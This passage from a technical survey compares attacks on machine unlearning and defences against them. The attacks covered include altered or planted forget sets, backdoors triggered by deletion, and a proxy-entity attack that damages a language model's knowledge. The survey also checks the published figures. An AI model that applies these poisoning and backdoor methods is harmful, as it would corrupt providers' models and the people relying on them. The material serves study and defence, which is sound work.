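The times also show that the number of parameters is a poor predictor of computing time. The white-box attack took 11 to 24 times as long on the ResNeXt-50 used for ImageNet as on the ResNet-18 used for CIFAR-10, although the ResNeXt-50 has only about twice as many parameters. Image size probably explains much of the difference, since an image at the usual resolution for ImageNet classifiers has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image.

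### Trial unlearning runs

The black-box times leave out the main practical obstacle, which is that someone has to let the attacker run trial deletions. The pseudocode for the ImageNet attack makes them easy to count. In each round, the attacker holds m candidate sets of altered images and makes p new versions of each. Every new version takes 2d trials to estimate a gradient from d random directions, plus one trial to measure the loss it causes. A search of T rounds therefore needs about

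$$Q = T\,m\,p\,(2d + 1)$$

trials. The timed setting has T = 1,000, m = p = 1 and d = 5, which gives 11,000.

The timed CIFAR-10 runs probably averaged over five directions too, although the pseudocode for CIFAR-10 doesn't average (d = 1). Without averaging, the same search would take 3,000 trials, and each would last 0.18 seconds. That is more than twice as long as a complete white-box step, which also computes derivatives. Averaging over five directions would take 11,000 trials of 0.05 seconds each. Even without averaging, the largest setting in the CIFAR-10 grid (5,000 rounds, m = 3 and p = 5) needs 225,000 trials.

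If each trial is a real deletion request for ten images, 11,000 trials add up to 110,000 images, more than twice the number in the CIFAR-10 training set. The trials are quick in these experiments only because the unlearner takes a single gradient step. If each took 30 seconds, the upper limit that Warnecke and colleagues report for a second-order update on their language model, all 11,000 would take nearly four days.

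Black-box attacks on CIFAR-10 take the same time with 10 or 100 images in the forget set, but are much weaker with 100. If the forget set has N pixel values, a gradient estimated from d random directions has an expected alignment with the true gradient of about √(d/N), where 1 means the same direction. With d = 5, this is 0.013 for 10 CIFAR-10 images and 0.004 for 100. To keep the same alignment with ten times as many images, the attacker needs ten times as many directions and therefore about ten times as many trials. Alignment isn't the only factor in an attack's strength, because the attack did more damage on ImageNet, where N is much larger.

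A surrogate avoids the trials. Huang and colleagues trained theirs for 50 passes over the data, which takes 2.5 million single-image gradients if they used all 50,000 training images. The white-box running time doesn't include this training, so an attacker without access to the hidden model has to add it. The attacker can reuse the surrogate for later forget sets and targets.

### DDPA compared with nine other attacks

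Zhou and colleagues made the broadest published comparison of the attacks when they evaluated DDPA. They ran ten attacks against the first-order update, the second-order update, unrolling SGD, amnesiac unlearning and SISA. Two of the rival attacks have not yet been described in this report. One deletes carefully prepared benign records that the model relies on, so that accuracy collapses. The other hides a backdoor that returns after the model is partially updated.

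The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 when the attacker deleted 5% of the training data. It also gives the times and success rates for a single request against a ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

| Attack | Goal in its own paper | CIFAR-100, range | CIFAR-100, mean | ImageNet, seconds before deletion | ImageNet, seconds after deletion | ImageNet, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
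| DDPA | Target chosen after training | 88.0–92.0 | 90.0 | 21.3 | 22.6 | 82.1 |
| Selective forgetting | Errors on chosen inputs | 80.0–90.0 | 86.2 | 25.6 | 27.4 | 68.4 |
| Benign-record deletion | Lower accuracy | 84.4–86.7 | 85.4 | 24.3 | 27.1 | 73.0 |
| UBA-Inf | Backdoor | 81.5–89.0 | 85.2 | 36.0 | 37.5 | 75.9 |
| Deferred backdoor | Backdoor | 81.2–87.1 | 84.8 | 23.6 | 26.2 | 68.8 |
| *Hidden Poison* | Error on one chosen image | 80.4–88.1 | 84.6 | 33.5 | 35.1 | 70.4 |
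| AdvUA | Weaker robustness | 80.2–85.5 | 83.7 | 21.4 | 30.7 | 75.3 |
| Backdoor by deletion | Backdoor | 65.0–89.0 | 82.0 | 22.6 | 24.9 | 73.8 |
| BAMU | Backdoor | 70.8–80.0 | 77.7 | 23.9 | 25.3 | 69.1 |
| Boundary records | Lower accuracy | 67.7–81.8 | 76.3 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 71.4 |

DDPA has the highest success rate against all five unlearners, but its lead is smaller than Zhou and colleagues claim. They state an average gain of 22.74% over the other attacks on CIFAR-100, but in their printed results DDPA averages 90.0% and the nine other attacks average 82.9%, a gain of 7.1 points. Only one of the 45 individual comparisons, with the backdoor by deletion under SISA, shows a gap larger than 22.74 points. The claimed gains for the other two datasets don't match the printed results either.

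| Test, 5% deleted | Claimed average gain (%) | Gain over the rivals' mean (points) | Gain over the best rival (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 22.74 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 16.07 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| LLaMA-3B, film reviews | 21.45 | 9.9 | 3.0 |

Reading the claims as relative increases doesn't explain the gap, since the relative gains are 8.6%, 7.3% and 13.8%. Larger deletions don't explain it either. On CIFAR-100, the gain over the mean of the competing methods was 2.9 points when the attacker deleted 10% of the data and 4.9 points at 20%.

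Part of DDPA's remaining lead may come from tuning, since Zhou and colleagues tuned several of its settings but ran the rival methods with their defaults. One of the tuned settings was the unlearning rate, which the provider would normally choose.

The competing attacks were designed for different goals, which also limits what a common success rate can show. Only the selective forgetting attack and *Hidden Poison* were designed to cause particular errors on unmodified inputs. Four others need a trigger in the input, and two are meant to cause general damage. Zhao and colleagues designed AdvUA to weaken robustness, so its success rate in a test of direct misclassification is a poor measure of how well it does that. UBA-Inf's success rate against SISA was almost 100% on CIFAR-10 in its own paper, compared with 81.5% here on different data and a different network.

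The comparison with UBA-Inf doesn't isolate the value of influence functions either, because the two attacks plant different records and have different goals. UBA-Inf can also gain about as much as DDPA's average lead of 4.8 points by deleting more data. It averaged 88.7% with 10% deleted and 91.7% with 20% deleted, so it passed DDPA's result with 5% deleted somewhere between those two levels.

Several of the paper's figures need checking before use. The success rates for benign-record deletion under unrolling SGD, amnesiac unlearning and SISA are 84.38%, 85.00% and 86.74% on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, although the network and the data differ. The training accuracies for DDPA with 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 groups on Tiny ImageNet are identical to those printed elsewhere for the five unlearning methods, so one set may be mislabeled. The paper also gives the size of the CIFAR-100 training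 set as 50,000 in one place and 5,000 in another, so a 5% deletion could mean 2,500 images or 250.

### Time for one target and for several

Zhou and colleagues present DDPA as the fastest attack when an attacker has two, three or five targets. Their comparison counts the time each of the other attacks needs to build a new set of poisoned records for every target, while DDPA uses one set throughout. DDPA's advantage is much smaller for a single request. It took 22.6 seconds, 9% less than the next fastest attack and 40% less than UBA-Inf.

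These times can't include training the model, because training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet's 1.3 million images takes far longer than half a minute. They may not include the search for DDPA's planted records either, because before deletion DDPA took 21.3 seconds and AdvUA, which plants nothing, took 21.4. Most of those 21 seconds are probably overhead that all ten attacks share. If so, the times are a poor measure of how much computation DDPA needs to find its group centres.

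The time after deletion is always slightly longer than the time before it, so it is probably a running total. If so, the deletion stage takes 1.2 seconds for DDPA, 9.3 for AdvUA and between 1.4 and 2.8 for the others. DDPA would then take about 27 seconds for five targets (21.3 + 5 × 1.2), and UBA-Inf would take 187 seconds if the attacker rebuilt its records each time.

The comparison should count rebuilding time for UBA-Inf, whose attacker has to plant new poison for each new target, but not for attacks that choose genuine training records after training. If AdvUA repeats only its deletion stage, five targets take 68 seconds instead of 153. For selective forgetting, assuming the test used its static version, five targets take 34 seconds instead of 137, and 34 seconds is close to DDPA's time.

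AdvUA's design would explain its longer deletion stage. The attacker runs the training records through the network once to find each victim's neighbours, but the effect of a deletion depends on the unlearned model, so the attacker has to simulate unlearning to choose which records to delete. A greedy search that tries every remaining candidate before each choice would need about 45,000 simulated updates to pick 100 records from 500 candidates. With continuous weights, the attacker can adjust all the candidates together, using one simulated update per search step. The attacker has to repeat most of this search for each new victim, because the neighbours and the direction of attack are different.

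A similar bias affects the test of targets chosen after training, where the competing attacks split their budget among the possible target classes. On CIFAR-100 with first-order unlearning, UBA-Inf's success rate falls from 89.0% for a known target to 21.7% with 5 possible classes and 11.2% with 20. This drop reflects a real limit on attacks that plant poison for one target. AdvUA's success rate falls from 80.2% to 13.8% and then 5.9%, but a real AdvUA attacker would wait until the target was known and use the whole budget on it.

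DDPA's success rate falls only from 92.0% to 88.3% with 20 possible classes. The attack's geometry may not explain why the drop is so small, because the default setting has five groups, which cover at most four independent directions in parameter space. The records within a group differ, so deleting selected parts of a group could provide more directions. But then the variety among the planted records would matter more than the regular arrangement of the group centres.

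### The designs side by side

The final table lists the main designs that degrade predictions. It leaves out the slow-down attack, which causes extra retraining rather than worse predictions. Times marked "Z" come from the single-request ImageNet test by Zhou and colleagues. The other times are for 1,000 steps on an A100, and the two sets are not comparable. Strengths come from each attack's own paper, and the papers used different forget-set sizes and models. A dash marks a design without a comparable time.

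In the column on second-order computation, solves take far more work than mixed derivatives. DDPA's entry is uncertain because Zhou and colleagues do not make clear whether the "conjugate algorithm" they use to map records to parameter vectors requires a solve. The last column shows which part of the work grows with the size of the model.

| Design | Access | Second-order computation | Measured time | Strength | Needed for each new target | Work that grows with the model |
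|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered records, white-box | Parameters | Mixed derivatives | 72 s on CIFAR-10, 795–1,758 s on ImageNet | Mean drop of 91–93 points on CIFAR-10 | New search | Every search step |
| Altered records, black-box | Loss after trial deletions | None | About 550 s on CIFAR-10, 945–2,200 s on ImageNet | Mean drop of 12–39 points on CIFAR-10 | New search and new trials | Every trial |
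| Altered records, surrogate | Similar training data | Mixed derivatives | – | Mean drop of 4–48 points on CIFAR-10 | New search, same surrogate | Surrogate training and search steps |
| Boundary records | Class probabilities | None | 25.5 s (Z) | Drop of about 6 points with 400 CIFAR-10 images | New boundary search | Every query |
| Bounded corrections | Parameters or a surrogate | Mixed derivatives, plus solves against second-order unlearning | – | 76% success with 6% of CIFAR-10 corrected, first-order unlearning | New search | Search steps and any solves |
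| Selective forgetting, static | Parameters | Solves only against second-order unlearning | 27.4 s (Z) | 80–82% success on CIFAR-10, first- and second-order unlearning | New search | Record gradients and any solves |
| AdvUA | Parameters or a surrogate | None with a greedy search | 30.7 s (Z) | About 88% of perturbed hard CIFAR-10 inputs fool the model | New neighbours and search | Network passes and simulated updates |
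| *Hidden Poison* | Gradients from a similar model | Mixed derivatives | 35.1 s (Z) | 14 of 30 attempts on CIFAR-10 | New planted records before training | Training two models and search steps |
| UBA-Inf | Surrogate and similar data | Mixed derivatives and eight solves | 37.5 s (Z) | 80–100% success on CIFAR-10 | New planted records before training | Surrogate training and solves |
| Backdoor by deletion, no poison | Parameters or a surrogate | None against first-order unlearning | 24.9 s (Z) | 72–92% success on CIFAR-10 | New search for records and trigger | Record gradients and search steps |
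| OptimAttack | Graph data and a surrogate | Mixed derivatives | – | Drop of 57 points for GIF on Pubmed | New planted nodes before training | Surrogate training and search steps |
| DDPA | Architecture, training process and parameters | Uncertain | 22.6 s (Z) | 88–92% success on CIFAR-100 | New choice of groups to delete | One parameter vector per group |

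## How checks on deletion requests change attack strength and cost

The attack strengths compared so far are for a provider that processes every request it receives. Checking requests first can stop some attacks and weaken others. The checks differ in how much training data the provider must keep and which honest requests they block.

### Stored hashes and embeddings

A provider that can't keep its training images can keep a short fingerprint of each one. The strictest kind is a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if one pixel changes. Hashes of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images take up 1.6 megabytes, at 32 bytes each. Checking deletion requests against these hashes would stop every altered record, but it would also reject an honest customer's request if their phone had recompressed the photo.

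Image hashes tolerate such differences because similar images get similar hashes. Huang and colleagues tested four kinds (average, perceptual, difference and wavelet hashing) and an embedding method called LPIPS, which compares the activations two images produce in a pretrained neural network. The provider refuses a request if the submitted image's hash or embedding is too far from every stored one.

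The tests used 100 CIFAR images. To imitate honest requests, the researchers re-saved the images as JPEGs at several quality settings. For malicious requests, they altered the images with their attack, both with and without a perturbation limit. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random malicious image is further from its original than a random honest copy is from its own. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

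The scores were above 0.7 in most cases without a perturbation limit, but often fell well below 0.5 with one, because the altered images were closer to the originals than the JPEG copies were. LPIPS went from highly effective to the weakest method. Refusing the closest images instead would not help, because exact copies would be refused too. A provider that insists on high-quality copies can set a tighter threshold, but it will reject more requests from honest customers.

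An L2 limit of 10 weakens the attack only slightly, reducing the accuracy drop by less than nine points. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of 10 means a typical change of 0.18 per value in a CIFAR-10 image, far more than ordinary JPEG compression causes. The limit therefore probably uses another pixel scale or covers all 100 images together, and anyone repeating the test would need to establish which.

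### Pixel distance and replacement with stored records

A provider that keeps complete copies, about 154 megabytes for CIFAR-10, can measure pixel distance directly. Attacks with small perturbations evaded this check too.

Stored copies are more useful as replacements for the submitted images. Huang and colleagues propose that the provider find the stored image closest to each submitted one and unlearn the stored image instead, so that the altered pixels never enter the update.

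Replacing a submitted record with its closest match in the training data still requires a distance threshold. Without one, a request to delete −8 from the model fitted to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 would delete the 1, which may belong to someone else. But the threshold can be loose enough to accept heavily compressed copies, because an altered image that passes only deletes a genuine record. The provider must also check that the requester owns the matching record, or attackers could delete other people's data by submitting similar records.

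Replacing submitted records with the stored copies doesn't stop an attacker who selects genuine records, since these already match, but it forces the attacker to use a weaker method. With ten CIFAR-10 images, the most damaging random selection did less than a third as much damage as altered records. An attacker who planted camouflage before training is unaffected, because that attack only needs the requested records to be deleted correctly. Replacement also prevents honest corrections, because the new contents have to come from the customer.

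### A trial run on held-out data

Before releasing an unlearned model, the provider can test it on held-out data. Huang and colleagues did not evaluate this check, but their measurements suggest what it would catch. The table compares the mean drops in held-out accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the spread in test accuracy after honest deletions, all in percentage points. The spread is presumably a standard deviation.

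| Images | Spread after honest deletions | White-box drop | Black-box drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9 | 80.2 | 35.6 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 82.3 | 24.7 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 80.8 | 14.2 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 81.5 | 10.1 |

Every mean drop is at least nine times the normal spread, so a provider could catch most of these attacks while refusing few honest requests. The same test would also catch the most harmful selections of genuine records if their damage extends to new images.

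The check takes little computation compared with training. If classifying an image takes a third as much computation as computing a gradient, testing 10,000 images is equivalent to computing about 3,300 gradients. This is about 33 times the computation of one ascent step on 100 images, but a fifteenth of that needed for a pass over the training set.

Targeted attacks are harder to detect. The weakest single-class attack on CIFAR-10 lowers accuracy on its target class by 17.1 points. If the other classes are unaffected, overall accuracy falls by only 1.7 points, so the provider has to test each class separately to detect the attack. Even per-class testing won't reveal an attack on one chosen image, or a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the held-out data.

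A provider that rejects the unlearned model may still have to delete the customer's record. It can retrain without the record, but attackers could then send harmful requests just to force retraining. The provider should also keep the test results private, because a black-box attacker could use reported losses to guide a search.

### Finding harmful corrections by their gradients

For corrections, Qian and colleagues let the provider process the request first and then look for harmful records. They reason that corrections meant to turn a bird into a "dog" must produce gradients similar to that of the bird picture labelled "dog". These gradients should stand out from those of other records in the same class. The defence has four steps:

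1. Apply the requested corrections to get the unlearned model.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on every training record, corrected or not, at the new parameters.
3. In each class, choose a fixed number of medoids. These are the records that minimise the total distance from each record's gradient to the nearest medoid's gradient.
4. Unlearn the isolated medoids.

Suppose four records have gradients 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0, and the provider chooses two medoids. The best choice is 1.1 and 5.0, which gives a total distance of 0.2 between the records and their nearest medoids. The record at 5.0 represents only itself, so the provider unlearns it. The method uses neither influence functions nor the Hessian, although Qian and colleagues call this "gradient influence".

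The table shows attack success rates and test accuracy, in per cent. The SISA tests used CIFAR-10 with three of five shards attacked, and the others used Dogfish.

| Unlearning method | Share corrected | Success, no defence | Success, defence | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | 4 | 52.5 | 0 | 62.9 | 74.2 |
| SISA | 10 | 97.5 | 2.5 | 61.2 | 71.1 |
| First-order update | 4 | 65.0 | 0 | 88.6 | 82.7 |
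| First-order update | 10 | 100 | 0 | 79.1 | 80.5 |
| Unrolling SGD | 4 | 62.5 | 0 | 88.7 | 83.3 |
| Unrolling SGD | 10 | 100 | 0 | 74.9 | 82.6 |

The defence kept the success rate at or below 5% in every reported test. On Tiny ImageNet, the rate fell from between 54% and 63% to between 0% and 5%. The error margins for Tiny ImageNet imply 26 or 32 attempts without the defence and, for the two nonzero results, 40 with it, so the comparison doesn't cover identical sets of attacks. On Dogfish, the defence lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points when the attacker had corrected 4% or 6% of the images, although Qian and colleagues conclude that it preserves or slightly improves accuracy.

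None of the reported tests used only honest corrections, so they don't show how many of these the defence would reverse. They also don't include an attacker who knows about the defence. Such an attacker could add a term to the search that keeps each corrected record's gradient close to those of other records in its class.

The paper gives no running time for the defence. Computing every record's gradient takes one pass over the training data, compared with the 20 passes Qian and colleagues used to train most models. Storing all the gradients would take terabytes for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so a provider would probably recompute them or use gradients from only some layers. Finding the best medoids exactly is impractical for large classes, so the researchers use random sampling to estimate which records to add or swap. Under SISA, the defence trains for another 200 passes, which roughly doubles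 the retraining for each attacked shard.

This defence looks for corrected records that remain in the training set. A complete deletion leaves no such record, so the defence can't detect when someone maliciously chooses which genuine records to request for deletion.

### Requests that contain only a name

Language-model providers can avoid altered forget sets by not accepting forget sets from customers. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MAGE, a method in which the customer supplies only a name or a short description. The provider then builds the forget set by querying its own model, and stores no training text.

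MAGE queries the model about the target ten times and keeps related names, dates and events that appear in at least 20% or 30% of the answers, depending on the benchmark. It repeats this for these items to build a graph of associations. It then uses linked pairs to write questions whose answer is the target, and also writes questions about neighbouring entities that the model should still be able to answer.

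Li and colleagues tested how well unlearning with MAGE's questions removes knowledge, but they did not test malicious requests. They averaged results for the language model Llama-2-7B over eight targets from RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. Gradient ascent with MAGE's questions lowered the overlap with the correct answers from 0.68 to 0.54, while the benchmark's own forget set lowered it to 0.60. Negative preference optimisation, which trains the model to treat the forgotten answers as rejected ones, lowered the overlap to 0.33. It also lowered the score on neighbouring knowledge from 0.69 to 0.40, so the forgetting spread well beyond the target.

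On TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, gradient ascent with MAGE's data reduced the probability of the correct answer from 0.995 to 0.149. The benchmark's own data reduced it to 0.035 but damaged the model's other knowledge more. Building the graph took an average of 88 rounds of ten queries for a famous person and 14 for a fictitious author, or about 880 and 140 queries.

A customer who supplies no training text can't append a harmful token sequence to it. But the short description they supply still enters the provider's prompts, and an attacker might use it to steer the questions. The provider also has to confirm that the customer is allowed to request removal of information about the named person. An honest customer who wants only one document removed gets a much broader deletion.

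MAGE may be open to another attack because it tolerates false statements. When Li and colleagues varied the share of correct statements in the forget set from 0% to 100%, the unlearning results hardly changed. An attacker could therefore name someone the model knows little about and make the provider unlearn invented text. This could be harmful, as suggested by the earlier finding that unseen text causes most of the collateral damage, but the MAGE experiments don't test it.

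### Removing one entity to damage another

Even a request that contains only permitted names can be malicious. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, describe an attack that damages a model's knowledge of a target by requesting the removal of other entities, called proxies. The attacker looks for proxies whose internal representations overlap with the target's:

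1. Put the target and each removable entity into the same set of questions, and record the model's activations at the entity's name in every layer.
2. Rescale the activations so that features common to all entities don't make every pair look similar.
3. Keep pairs whose cosine similarity is at least 0.9 in enough layers, but drop entities that overlap with the target in too many layers, because removing these would cause broad damage.
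4. Request removal of the proxies with the highest similarity.

The attack can use proxies that look unrelated to the target. Across 10,078 pairs, the names had a mean lexical overlap of only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a reviewer who looks for similar names would miss many of the proxies. An attacker without access to the model's activations can choose proxies using a related model. On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, proxies chosen using a related 14-billion-parameter model sometimes did more damage than those chosen with full access.

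The experiments covered general facts (CounterFact), medical terms (UMLS) and demographic groups (SBIC). A separate language model graded answers from 0 to 1. Across two models and two unlearning methods, the attack lowered the targets' scores by an average of 0.33, compared with 0.05 for the same number of random proxies. Scores for unrelated entities fell by 0.08 with the attack and 0.03 with random proxies. The two sets of requests were not matched on how much the model forgot about the proxies, so part of the gap may come from stronger unlearning.

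The proposed defence, SAUP, compares each request with a list of protected entities before unlearning. It then honours the request and retrains the model on any protected entities at risk. If g_V is the gradient for restoring a protected entity and g_U is the gradient for restoring a requested one, SAUP replaces g_V with

$$g_V - \max\left(0, \frac{g_V \cdot g_U}{\lVert g_U \rVert^2}\right) g_U$$

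For example, if g_V is (2, 1) and g_U is (1, 0), the provider uses (0, 1), which leaves out the direction that would restore the requested entity. Other loss terms push the two entities' representations apart, keep the requested entity suppressed and preserve unrelated knowledge.

The table gives scores for LLaMA-3.1-8B, another language model, with gradient ascent.

| Data | Target: original | Target: attacked | Target: with SAUP | Proxies: original | Proxies: attacked | Proxies: with SAUP |
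|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| UMLS | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| SBIC | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

SAUP restored most of the lost knowledge about the targets, but it also partly undid the deletion the customer had requested. In the worst case, CounterFact with negative preference optimisation, the proxies' score rose from 0.29 to 0.59, reversing 54% of its earlier fall. On the Qwen model, the proxies' scores changed by between −0.05 and +0.08. SAUP also requires extra training and access to the model's activations, and it protects only the entities on the provider's list.

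Li and colleagues compared SAUP with a check of the model's answers after unlearning. The answer check did not flag 25% to 35% of the targets that SAUP had marked as at risk when it used one question per entity, and 5% to 18% when it used three kinds of question. Some of these targets may not have been damaged, since overlapping representations indicate only a risk of harm. Repairs guided by the answer check also restored more knowledge of the entities the customer wanted removed. On the medical terms, for instance, the proxies' score rose to 0.70, compared with 0.62 under SAUP.
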